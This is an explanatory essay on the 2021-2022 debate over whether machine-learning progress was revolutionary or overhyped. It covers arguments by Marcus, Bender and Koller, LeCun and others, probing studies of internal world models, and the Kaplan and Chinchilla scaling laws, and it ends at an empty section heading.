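# Was Machine-Learning Progress Revolutionary or Overhyped? The Debate of 2021 and 2022 and the Evidence Since

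## What was in dispute in 2021 and 2022

Deep learning is a way of making software without writing out its rules. Engineers set up a neural network, a many-layered arrangement of simple equations, and a computer adjusts it until it gives good answers on a large set of examples. Between 2020 and 2022, a few companies used the technique to build systems that wrote essays and computer code, drew pictures on request and predicted the shapes of proteins. Researchers disagreed about what this meant. Proponents held that the progress was transformative or soon would be. Sceptics held that the progress was overstated and the systems unreliable, or that extending the same methods would never produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.

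Much of the debate took place in essays, blogs and private email. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) described one set of exchanges involving the psychologists Steven Pinker and Gary Marcus, the computer scientist Ernest Davis, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the blogger Scott Alexander. They knew the same examples and disagreed less about what the systems did than about what that implied.

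### How a network learns, and what a language model does

To name the object in a photograph, a neural network feeds the pixel values into its first layer, which multiplies them by adjustable numbers called parameters, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums. Each later layer does the same with the previous layer's results, and the last layer gives the answer.

Nobody chooses the parameters by hand. Chawla, Nakov and colleagues (2023), in *Ten years after ImageNet*, lay out the procedure that finds them. It needs a set $D$ of examples, each an input $x$ with its right answer $y$. It also needs a loss function $\ell$, which measures how far the network's output $f(w,x)$ falls from $y$ when the parameters have the values $w$. The computer then repeats one step:

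$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha \, \nabla_{w} \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \ell\big(f(w_t,x),\,y\big)$$

The symbol $\nabla$ stands for the gradient, the direction of change in the parameters that would raise the total error fastest. The minus sign means the parameters move in the opposite direction, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. After enough steps the error is usually small, and it may also be small on examples outside $D$. Researchers call this method gradient descent, and it is the same whether $x$ is a photograph, a sentence or a protein.

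Machine learning depends on having examples. AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet image-labelling contest in 2012 and made neural networks popular again, had eight layers and 60 million parameters and took six days to train. The ImageNet database held over 14 million images, which people had labelled by hand. Text doesn't need this labelling, because the right answers are already in it. For example, a network can be trained to guess the word "language" when it is hidden in the sentence "Julia is a better language than Python".

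A GPT-style language model takes in text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper in which OpenAI presented GPT-3, gives an example that shows why this was more interesting than it sounds. The researchers wrote a prompt that explained that to do a "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, and ended it where a sample sentence should begin. GPT-3 continued with a game of tag in which an excited little sister "started doing these crazy farduddles." The word is made up, so the model could not have copied the sentence. The prompt also contained one worked example with a different made-up word. GPT-3 had no other instruction, and its parameters did not change. Earlier practice was to retrain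 a model on thousands of solved examples. In what the paper calls few-shot learning, the user instead shows the model a few in the prompt.

The same paper has less impressive examples. When the researchers gave GPT-3 clumsy sentences to correct, it rightly changed "The patient was died" to "The patient died". But when it corrected the grammar of a sentence about Mary arranging for John to rent a house cheap, it dropped the word "cheap", losing a fact.

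GPT-3 worked on much the same principle as its predecessor, GPT-2, but had 175 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), GPT-2 mostly lacked GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from the prompt. Much of the later dispute is about how to interpret the new ability that appeared when OpenAI made the model over a hundred times bigger.

### The systems that set off the argument

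Five systems came up again and again.

- May 2020: GPT-3, from OpenAI, translated, answered questions and did three-digit arithmetic from a few examples in the prompt.
- Late 2020: AlphaFold 2, from the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, predicted the three-dimensional structure of a protein from its sequence of amino acids.
- July 2021: Codex, a GPT model with further training on public computer code, wrote short Python programs from English descriptions. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, report that it solved 28.8% of 164 test problems at the first attempt, where GPT-3 solved none. A version of it ran GitHub Copilot, a commercial programming assistant.
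- April 2022: DALL-E 2, also from OpenAI, made pictures from captions. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, show a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square and a corgi's head as an exploding nebula. Its training drew on about 650 million captioned images, by the count in *Image Generation Models* (2026).
- April 2022: PaLM, from Google, did the same kinds of language task as GPT-3 with up to 540 billion parameters, the figure in *Survey of different Large Language Model Architectures* (2024).

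AlphaFold 2 differed from the other four systems, which learned from huge general collections of text, code or images and which people could put to uses that nobody had planned. AlphaFold 2 did one job. Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning, says in LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, that the models that work well for proteins are specialised ones. AlphaFold 2 was therefore strong evidence that deep learning could solve a hard scientific problem, but rather weak evidence about what a larger GPT-3 would do. People who cited "recent progress" in 2022 often meant both AlphaFold 2 and general models like GPT-3.

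### Earlier springs and winters

Similar enthusiasm had ended in disappointment before, as the sceptics knew well. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) describes a cycle of "springs", when predictions and money flow, and "winters", when disappointment cuts off both. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron, a rudimentary ancestor of today's neural networks, to lead to a machine able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself, and be conscious of its existence." In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that perceptrons could solve only very limited kinds of problem, and in 1973 the Lighthill report to the British government was extremely negative about the whole field. Funding fell sharply in Britain and the United States. A second spring came in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that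 applied rules written by human specialists, and with large state programmes in Japan and the United States. The rules failed in situations their writers had not foreseen, and by the end of the decade another winter had begun. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to leave "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

Proponents told this history differently. Browning and LeCun argue in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, a June 2022 essay, that each obstacle critics had declared fatal to neural networks "proved a temporary hurdle." Early networks could not compute nonlinear functions until a training method called backpropagation made it possible in the 1980s. The later obstacles were the difficulty of training the networks, then a shortage of data and computing power, then the need for too many hand-labelled examples.

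Both readings fit the facts, but neither is much use as a forecast. The expert systems that failed in the 1980s were hand-written rules, very different from GPT-3, so their failure is little evidence about it. And a "temporary" obstacle can last a long time. Neural networks got past the 1969 objection in the 1980s but took over image recognition only after 2012. Someone who predicted in 1970 that neural networks would work was right, but for decades would have been wrong to expect it within ten years.

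### Four claims under two words

Someone who called the progress of 2021 "revolutionary" might have been asserting any of four things, and someone who called it "overhyped" might have been denying any of them:

- that the systems could do remarkable new things (the capability claim);
- that larger models, more data and more computation would keep extending what they could do (the scaling claim);
- that they were dependable enough to use (the reliability claim);
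- that they would transform the economy (the economic claim).

None of these implies the next. A system can be astonishing and useless, or dull and worth billions.

The two sides disagreed little about what the models could do. In Aaronson's summary, both considered GPT-3 mind-boggling and also only a text predictor, but one side stressed the first point and the other the second. Pinker, a sceptic, thought it "unquestionably awesome" at extrapolating text and admitted that such networks had refuted his intuitions about what they could do.

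Pinker disagreed with the proponents about scaling, doubting that bigger models would stop making silly mistakes. He also thought "general intelligence" was too vague to be a goal. He observed that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer their email or draft a legal brief, except to show that it could fake one. Yet in the same exchange he warned that an AI system designed to replace workers might cause mass unemployment. By Aaronson's account, Hofstadter was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities, but was also terrified of how powerful its successors would become.

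The scaling claim has a weak and a strong version, and much of the heated argument came from people attacking the strong version while their opponents defended the weak one. The weak version holds that larger models will keep getting better. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that several participants at a workshop on GPT-3 expected this and found it remarkable that new abilities had come from size and data alone. The strong version holds that scaling is enough to reach human-level AI. Brown and colleagues, who made GPT-3, did not believe this. They wrote in 2020 that scaling up pure text prediction was "likely to hit limits", because the training treats every word as equally important and the model has no contact with the physical world. They suggested adding human feedback, reinforcement learning (training by reward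 for good outcomes) and images.

Developers later did much of this. Chawla and colleagues note that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, combined text prediction with reinforcement learning. The success of language models since then is therefore good evidence for the weak version, but it cannot show how far scaling alone would have gone.

LeCun is the clearest case of someone who accepts one claim and rejects another. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, and in 2022 he was chief AI scientist at Meta. In his essay with the philosopher Browning, he praises GPT-3 and warns that betting against deep learning has been a mistake, but lists the idea that one can build human-like intelligence just by scaling up among "the silliest bits of hype". Lokmat Times' *Most of today's AI will never lead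 to true human intelligence* (2022) relays a September interview in which he called giant text-predicting models "necessary but not sufficient". By then he had published a proposal for a different kind of system, which would learn to predict the effects of its actions and use the predictions to plan. Benzon's *Yann LeCun, A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* reproduces the abstract.

This annoyed Marcus, perhaps the most persistent of the sceptics, who complained in *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?* (2022) that LeCun was repeating, sometimes almost word for word, criticisms from a 2018 paper that LeCun had dismissed at the time as "mostly wrong". The two men now agreed that scaling would not suffice, but they disagreed about what else was needed. Marcus wanted to build explicit rules for handling symbols into the machine, while LeCun thought a network could learn to handle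 symbols from experience.

LeCun's views have changed little since. In 2026, by then at a new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, he told James Manyika of Google that he had no doubt machines would one day match humans in every domain, and that language models still could not properly predict and plan. Another of the field's founders has similar doubts. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that the age of scaling ran from 2020 to 2025 and the field is now back in an age of research, "just with big computers."

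The Codex paper has an unusually clean measurement for the reliability claim. Chen and colleagues gave one version of Codex extra training on correct, self-contained functions and let it try each problem 100 times. At least one attempt was right for 77.5% of the problems, while a single attempt was right for 37.7%. When the researchers used the model's own probabilities to choose one of the 100 answers, the chosen answer was right for 44.5%. These results would support both a proponent who said the system was able to solve more than three quarters of the problems and a sceptic who said it usually got them wrong.

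Which number matters depends on how easily someone can check the answer. A programmer can run tests and discard the bad attempts, but a car on a motorway gets only one attempt. Marcus made roughly this distinction in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay for the magazine Nautilus. He was content to use deep learning to find a rabbit in his holiday photographs, where a mistake does no harm, but not for radiology or driving, where a mistake can kill someone.

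For the economic claim to hold, the technology must be reliable at a tolerable price, and firms, regulators and customers must then change what they do. Experts who were right about the technology could still be badly wrong about its economic effects. Hinton told a conference in 2016 that it was "completely obvious" deep learning would outdo radiologists within five years, and that medicine should stop training them. Marcus replied in the Nautilus essay that, as of March 2022, not one radiologist had lost a job to it. This is strong evidence against Hinton's timetable for hospitals, but it has little bearing on whether GPT-3's successors would improve.

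### What counts as hype

Hype here means a claim stronger than its evidence. Some writers use a stricter definition. Blix, in *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, defines AI hype as a promise that a tool can do something, or soon will, when in fact it can't or won't. That definition is hard to apply to a debate that was mostly about the future, because nobody can identify hype about the future until the future arrives. With a standard based on evidence, readers can judge a claim as soon as it is made. Under that standard, hype can also come true. Machines can now talk, see and write, as the Navy expected in 1958, but its expectations were still hype because nothing about the perceptron supported them.

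Dismissals of neural networks can also go beyond their evidence. Minsky and Papert's proof covered only the simplest networks, but they expressed doubts about more complex ones too. Marcus, who is no advocate of neural networks, calls those doubts "in hindsight unduly pessimistic."

Warnings can also spread hype. Lee Vinsel, described in Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* as a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, connects the term with the writer Cory Doctorow's example of Meta, which tells investors that its technology is amazingly good at making people buy things. A critic who warns the public about Meta's power over minds without checking whether the technology works has believed the sales pitch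 and helped to spread it. But calling a warning criti-hype doesn't refute it. Hofstadter's dread of GPT-3's successors and Hinton's confidence about radiology both rested on a guess about how fast the technology would improve, and the same kind of evidence is relevant to both.

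## Arguments from principle about what learning from data can achieve

Several researchers thought they could judge in advance how far deep learning would go, by reasoning from premises about minds, language or the history of the field. Some of those premises later became testable, and the results do not clearly favour either side.

### Four ways to misjudge progress

Mitchell blamed the cycle of springs and winters partly on four mistaken assumptions. The first is that success at one task is a step towards general intelligence. People greeted IBM's chess computer Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, and later described GPT-3 similarly. Mitchell borrowed the engineer Stuart Dreyfus's comparison of such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

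The tree-climbing comparison fits Deep Blue, which could play only chess, better than it fits GPT-3, because the range of tasks a single system could do had grown. GPT-3 could pick up new tasks from a few examples in a prompt. The comparison also assumes that the field's approach cannot reach its goal, which was the point in dispute.

The second assumption is that tasks that are easy for people will be easy for machines. In 2016 the deep-learning researcher Andrew Ng suggested that AI could soon automate almost any mental task that takes a person less than a second. Mitchell answers with Moravec's paradox, the observation by the roboticist Hans Moravec that it is comparatively easy to make computers play chess or do well on intelligence tests, but hard to give them the perception and movement skills of a one-year-old. Those skills evolved over a very long time, so people don't notice how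 hard they are.

The paradox has held for driving but not for conversation, and readers in 2021 could not have predicted that difference from the argument. Mitchell's list of things that are easy for people and hardest for machines included making sense of a scene, walking down a crowded pavement and carrying on a conversation. Machines now converse well. LeCun told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that language had turned out to be easy for machines and the real world had not, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He said that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere.

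Mitchell's third criticism is of what the computer scientist Drew McDermott called "wishful mnemonics" in 1976. A programmer who names the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has not proved that it understands anything, and may well fool himself. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believes that it understands. Mitchell's modern examples include tests with names like "Reading Comprehension Dataset". When programs beat the human score on such tests, news outlets announced in headlines that computers were getting better than people at reading.

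She is right, but her point doesn't support any forecast, because weak and strong systems can both have flattering names. McDermott's test also applies to unflattering mnemonics such as "parrot".

The fourth assumption is that intelligence is all in the brain. Hinton once predicted that networks would understand documents at a human level when they had as many connections as a brain, and he left reaching that number to "the hardware people". Mitchell cites research on embodied cognition, which suggests that human thought depends on bodies, emotions and social life. But this is evidence about people, and Pinker, though a sceptic, noted in his exchange with Aaronson that an artificial system can match or exceed a natural one while working differently, as aeroplanes do. Mitchell answers in a footnote that machines working among people will need the same basic knowledge of the world. She may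 be right, but it doesn't follow that they would need a body to get it.

Mitchell makes a fairly strong case against predicting dates with confidence. She never claimed that deep learning would fail, but called it a matter of debate whether more layers and more data would bring understanding.

### Whether examples can teach a rule

Marcus had a more specific complaint, about the kind of computation that a network learns. His argument in the Nautilus essay comes to this:

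1. To deal reliably with unfamiliar cases, a system must be able to apply an operation to a variable, whatever value the variable happens to have.
2. A network trained on examples learns to approximate the right answers near those examples. It does not learn the operation.
3. So a trustworthy general system needs explicit machinery for symbols. Symbols alone do badly at recognising images and speech, so the system should be a hybrid of the two.

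He illustrates this with school algebra. In $x = y + 2$, $x$ and $y$ are variables and + is an operation. If $y = 12$, you bind $y$ to 12, add 2 and get $x = 14$. The same procedure works for a number you have never seen in this equation, even one with fifty digits. Almost all ordinary software is built from steps like this. A word processor's "copy" command, for example, works on any text, even if it doesn't resemble anything copied before.

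Marcus supported the second premise with an experiment he described to Hoffmann in *‘Not on the Best Path’*. In 1998 he trained small neural networks on the simple task of outputting the number they received, $f(x) = x$. The training numbers were all even and written in binary. The networks handled some even numbers they had not seen, but failed systematically on odd ones.

It is easy to see why. In binary, every even number ends in 0: twelve is 1100 and thirteen is 1101. Consider a parameter $w$ that multiplies the last digit on its way into the network. Gradient descent changes $w$ in proportion to

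$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = \delta \cdot x_{\text{last}}$$

where $\delta$ measures how much the unit that receives the digit contributed to the error. If $x_{\text{last}}$ is 0 in every example, the gradient is always 0 and $w$ stays at its random starting value. Meanwhile the right answer for the last output digit is always 0, so training pushes that output towards 0. Shown 1101, the network will tend to answer 1100.

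But nothing in the training data ruled this out, because "copy the number" and "copy the number, but end it with a 0" fit every even example equally well. People prefer the first rule, but nothing steered the network toward it. Adding odd numbers to the training set fixes the problem. The experiment therefore shows that a network can miss a simple rule when its examples have a gap, but not how many gaps remain after a network has trained on a large part of the internet.

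Marcus had other reasons for wanting hybrids. Much human knowledge exists only in symbolic form, and relearning it all seemed wasteful to him. Symbolic programs do arithmetic dependably and suit formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a program behaves as it should. He also pointed to a December 2021 contest at NetHack, a dungeon game that generates a new map every time, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by about three to one. That was good evidence about the learning methods of 2021, though the game had been chosen to be hard for them.

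Scott Alexander disputed the second premise in a June 2022 post on Astral Codex Ten. He read Marcus as treating world-modelling as a special faculty that networks lack, and he suspected that no such faculty exists. On his account, a brain starts by predicting simple patterns, then predicts patterns in those patterns, and world-modelling is one of the deepest levels. He pointed out that when one part of a brain dies, another can usually take over its work, which suggests that the parts differ mainly in what they have learned. He also thought the roughly five million years between chimpanzees and humans gave evolution enough time to enlarge the brain but not to produce a fundamentally new kind. Finally, he argued that people are bad at logic too. He put Marcus's own trick questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%, and nobody would take the child's mistakes as evidence of a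 missing brain lobe.

If that is right, a larger network might learn to model the world in the same way. But one child is a tiny sample, and Alexander conceded that nobody knows how to compare a brain's size with a network's. He put his confidence in the theory at close to 50-50. The theory only had to be possible for his argument to work, because he concluded no more than that GPT-3's blunders had not ruled it out.

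Marcus, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, protested that he had never claimed to have ruled anything out. Companies had given scaling a very well-funded trial, he wrote, and the failures were evidence, though not proof, that researchers should try something else. He said he would change his mind if a "GPT-10" that was just a bigger GPT-3 could watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters' motives. The test is fair, but nobody has built such a system, because developers have since added so much besides size.

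### Whether text can teach meaning

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a bolder claim than Marcus did. They argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only to predict text cannot in principle learn meaning, however much text it gets.

The argument depends on their definitions. *Form* is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. *Meaning* is a relation $M \subseteq E \times I$, a set of pairs $(e, i)$ in which $e$ is an expression and $i$ is something a speaker could intend to communicate with it. Understanding means recovering $i$ from $e$. The intentions are about things outside language, such as a window to open or a person's date of birth. A language model's training data contains only the expressions. They argue that nobody can work out from the expressions alone how expressions and intentions are paired.

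Bender and Koller illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph over an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is superb at statistics, and in time it can predict B's replies very well. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes smoothly. When A describes a coconut catapult she has made, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say such things, and A is satisfied. Then a bear attacks, and A, who has some sticks, begs for advice on making a weapon. Here, they argue, the octopus would fail, because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is. When they gave GPT-2 the same request, one of its suggestions was to strap the sticks to your chest and run.

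Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, accepts the proof for definitions of meaning like this one but disputes what people infer from it. Under such a definition, a translation program could use a rich internal model of the world to interpret every sentence and still involve no meaning, if it had learned that model from text. The argument therefore gives no basis for predicting how well a system will do on tasks whose input and output are both text, or for strong predictions about models that also train on images or other data. Bender and Koller themselves exempt systems whose training adds something beyond form, as the training of most leading models now does.

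Bender and Koller's octopus argument does make a prediction, though, and so does their appendix, where they gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and got nonsense back. They judged the problem to be beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM." GPT-3 disproved this the same year by doing arithmetic. Bender and Koller also argued that a model trained only on computer code could never learn to run it, because it never sees what programs do. Colleagues objected that public code is full of tests that state what a program should output for a given input. Bender and Koller conceded that the tests provide partial grounding, but held that a learner would need its developers' help to recognise them as tests. Ordinary prose contains plenty of similar material, including advice on dealing with bears.

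The phrase "stochastic parrots" came a year later and stuck. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities, without reference to meaning. The paper rightly noted that people make sense of a text by automatically imagining what its writer had in mind, even when there is no writer, so fluent output seems more thoughtful than it is. But it also said that a model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world". That goes beyond the octopus thought experiment, because it is a claim about what is inside the network, which researchers can examine.

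### Looking inside the network

Li, Hopkins and colleagues did so in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained a small GPT-style network on sequences of legal moves from the board game Othello. The network received only the names of the squares played, without the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to continue games with legal moves almost every time. The researchers then trained a second program, called a probe, to identify from the network's internal activity which squares were empty and which held a black or a white disc. The probe was usually right. A probe can pick up information that a network never uses, so they also altered the internal activity to correspond to a slightly different board. The network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board.

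This is strong evidence that learning to predict sequences can give a network an internal model of whatever generated them, and that the network uses that model. It counts against the claim in *Stochastic Parrots* and supports Alexander's guess. It doesn't affect Bender and Koller's definition, for the reason Bowman gave.

However, the world is messier than Othello, which has 64 squares and strict rules. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained a network on turn-by-turn taxi routes through New York. It nearly always proposed a legal next turn. But the street map they reconstructed from its answers contained streets that do not exist, and the network did much worse when they forced it to take detours. The pattern resembles one Marcus described in 1998. So although networks can learn models of a world from sequences, a network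 can also perform almost perfectly with a model that is badly wrong.

### How much to build in

If a machine needs a model of the world, its designers must decide how much of that model to build in. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) argued that they should build in only general methods, namely search and learning, and let the machine discover space, objects and the rest. In his account of the field's history, researchers like to build their own knowledge into their programs, which helps at first but later holds the programs back. As computation gets cheaper, search and learning eventually overtake these programs because they can use more and more of it. Massive search beat the world chess champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later, and in speech recognition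 statistical methods had already displaced hand-made knowledge of words and vocal tracts.

Mitchell wanted nearly the opposite. She thought common sense would require giving machines the core knowledge that infants have about space, time and causality.

Sutton's record of past contests is impressive, but those contests had already finished, and most had a clear measure of success. He also grants that modern vision networks keep convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image. Researchers built in the assumption that an object is the same wherever it appears. The essay also gives GPT-3 less support than the model's admirers supposed. Sutton wanted machines that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered," but a network trained to imitate human writing contains a great deal of what people have discovered. Reasoning models, which also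 learn from trial and error, fit his recommendation better.

LeCun's proposal of June 2022 falls between the two, since people design the parts and the machine learns what goes in them. The summary *[LeCun] A path towards autonomous machine intelligence* (2022) lists three problems he wanted to solve: how machines can learn about the world largely by observation, how they can reason and plan in ways compatible with gradient descent, and how they can plan at several levels of detail. His central component is a world model, a network that turns a scene into an abstract description and predicts the next description without generating the scene pixel by pixel. In a video of a street, for example, it doesn't need to predict how each leaf will move, which would be impossible.

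The argument that learning from data has limits starts from efficiency. In LeCun's example, a teenager learns to drive quickly because he or she already has a good idea of how objects behave. Pinker made a related point about language, that GPT-3 needed about 10,000 years' worth of speech, while a child gets pretty good after three years. Both comparisons show that brains learn more efficiently. They do not show that a less efficient method can't reach the same ability, since a company can train a model on 10,000 years' worth of text. Collecting that much data on car crashes is harder, so the argument is stronger for robots and cars than for text.

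*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun has since left Meta to build world models. Yet according to 凤凰网, he conceded in Seoul that predicting the next word works very well for programming and mathematics, once standard examples of what pattern-matching could not do. World models were still his candidate for the next breakthrough, four years after he proposed them.

### Are today's systems the hybrids Marcus wanted?

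Many current systems pair a language model with ordinary software. To compute $x = y + 2$ for a fifty-digit $y$, a model can write a line of code and pass it to an interpreter, which returns the exact answer. A model can propose a mathematical proof, and a proof checker accepts or rejects each step by fixed rules. Models also query search engines and keep notes in files.

Today's systems come close to the standard Marcus set in 2022. He said he would count it as a paradigm shift if language models became only one component of a larger architecture, with a memory for symbolic propositions that the system could read and write. The notes that today's systems keep are mostly plain prose, which is not quite what he described. But the interpreter and the proof checker manipulate symbols in exactly his sense. His advice to use symbol manipulation was good, because these tools supply the dependability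 he said they would.

Marcus's second premise has held up less well. Before the interpreter can run a program, the network has to write it, which means choosing the variables, binding them correctly and putting the operations in the right order, often for a problem that nobody has posed before. A network that could only interpolate between remembered cases would mostly write useless programs. So each time a tool-using system solves a new problem, the result supports Marcus's recommendation but weakens one of his reasons for it.

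Both sides can claim the same systems. Search is one of Sutton's two favoured methods, while Marcus counts the tree search in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as symbolic. In the Nautilus essay he also counts AlphaFold 2 as a hybrid, because its designers gave it built-in ways to represent three-dimensional structure. By that standard a convolutional network might also qualify, and the term would exclude very little. Marcus anticipated this, writing to Alexander that both camps could declare victory if the first AGI were half language model and half symbolic system.

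### What an argument can settle by itself

Aaronson's argument in his exchange with Pinker succeeds by claiming little. He admitted that he could define general intelligence no better than Pinker could, and instead described a machine that says whatever Einstein would have said but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity in hours and general relativity a few days later. If thinking is computation, a simulation of Einstein's brain could do this in principle, and most people would call it superintelligent.

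Pinker replied that Einstein was not brilliant in many fields, and cited Einstein's belief that only a world government could prevent mankind's self-destruction. He added that the space of possible theories is so vast that searching it a thousand times faster would hardly help, and that experiments would still take just as long. Aaronson answered the point about search in the comments, saying that the simulated Einstein would have the real one's talent for shortcuts as well as the extra speed. That seems right, but Pinker's point about experiments stands, because particle accelerators would not run any faster.

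None of this bears on GPT-3, as Aaronson said. One could accept the argument and still think that language models had made no progress toward the goal. He called how far they had come an engineering question. He expected to know vastly more by the end of the decade, including whether models could reject absurd premises or produce original mathematical proofs, and by 2026 they were producing such proofs.

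Reasoning alone can thus show that something is possible, or that a set of examples leaves a question open, as the even numbers do. It can also prove a limit for a machine that someone has described exactly, as Minsky and Papert's did for simple perceptrons. It is less reliable when the conclusion extends to machines that nobody has described yet. Marcus deliberately left one gap in the training of his 1998 networks. Researchers have to measure how often a model trained on trillions of words encounters a gap in its training, and whether a larger model encounters fewer.

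## Measurements of what scaling buys

Between 2020 and 2022, several laboratories trained families of language models that differed mainly in size, and compared them. Prediction error fell so regularly as the models grew that researchers could fit formulas to it. It was harder to establish how useful the lower error was.

### The first scaling law

At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on text from the web. They then measured how well each network predicted text it had not seen, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If a network gives probability $p$ to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is $-\ln p$. That is zero if the network was certain and 2.3 if it gave the right token a 10% chance. When the networks had plenty of text and training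 time, the average loss $L$ followed a power law:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N}, \qquad \alpha_N \approx 0.076, \quad N_c \approx 8.8 \times 10^{13}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, excluding those that only encode the vocabulary and the positions of words. The team fitted the constants $\alpha_N$ and $N_c$ to their results. The exponent $\alpha_N$ sets how fast the loss falls as $N$ grows. $N_c$ depends on details such as how the software cuts text into tokens, and has no deeper meaning.

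For a network of one billion parameters, the loss is $L = (8.8 \times 10^{13}/10^{9})^{0.076} \approx 2.38$. For ten billion, it is about 1.99. Each tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.076} \approx 0.84$, a fall of 16%. The smaller network typically assigns the correct token a probability of about 9% ($e^{-2.38}$), and the larger one about 14%.

That is a modest improvement for a tenfold increase in size, but the regularity of the trend impressed people. It held over six orders of magnitude in size with no sign of a bend. The shape of the network hardly mattered, since a deep, narrow network and a shallow, wide one with the same number of parameters differed in loss by only a few percent.

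Kaplan and colleagues also calculated how to divide a fixed amount of computation, which is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, between model size and training text. They advised developers with ten times as much computation to make the model about five times larger and use only about twice as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but all three were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

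### Why Chinchilla changed the advice

The advice was wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind, varying both size and the amount of text, and fitted a formula with three terms:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.28}}$$

$N$ is again the number of parameters, and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E = 1.69$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue. The second term, with $A = 406.4$, is the extra loss from using a finite network. The third, with $B = 410.7$, is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text.

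Putting Gopher's numbers into the formula shows what had gone wrong:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Gopher made ten times larger | 2.8 trillion | 300 billion | 0.024 | 0.251 | 1.965 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |

Making Gopher ten times larger would take ten times the computation and lower the loss by 0.028, or 1.4%. Chinchilla, with a quarter of Gopher's parameters and about the same computation, is predicted to improve on Gopher's loss by twice that amount. The 16% from the earlier law applied only to networks with as much text as they could use, which the largest models no longer had.

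DeepMind built Chinchilla to test this. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6%, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. Chinchilla was also smaller, so it needed less compute to run.

Hoffmann and colleagues gave two reasons why the earlier estimate had favoured larger networks. The first concerned the step size of gradient descent, which developers shrink on a schedule during training. This works best if the schedule ends when the training text runs out. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every network and taken readings partway through, so short training runs looked worse than they would have with a schedule of the right length. The second reason was that most of the networks Kaplan's team trained were very small.

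The new advice was to increase model size and training text in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, GPT-3 should have been trained on around four trillion tokens. The exact constants are less certain than the published confidence intervals suggest. One interval for an exponent was only 0.001 wide, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputed the intervals. The rule also covers only the cost of training. A company with many users may do better to train a smaller model on more text than the rule advises, because each answer then costs less.

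The regularity held, but the recommendation that companies had drawn from it lasted about two years. This was awkward for anyone who had measured progress by parameter count. It was also good news for proponents, because the same computers could produce better models.

### What proponents read into the curves

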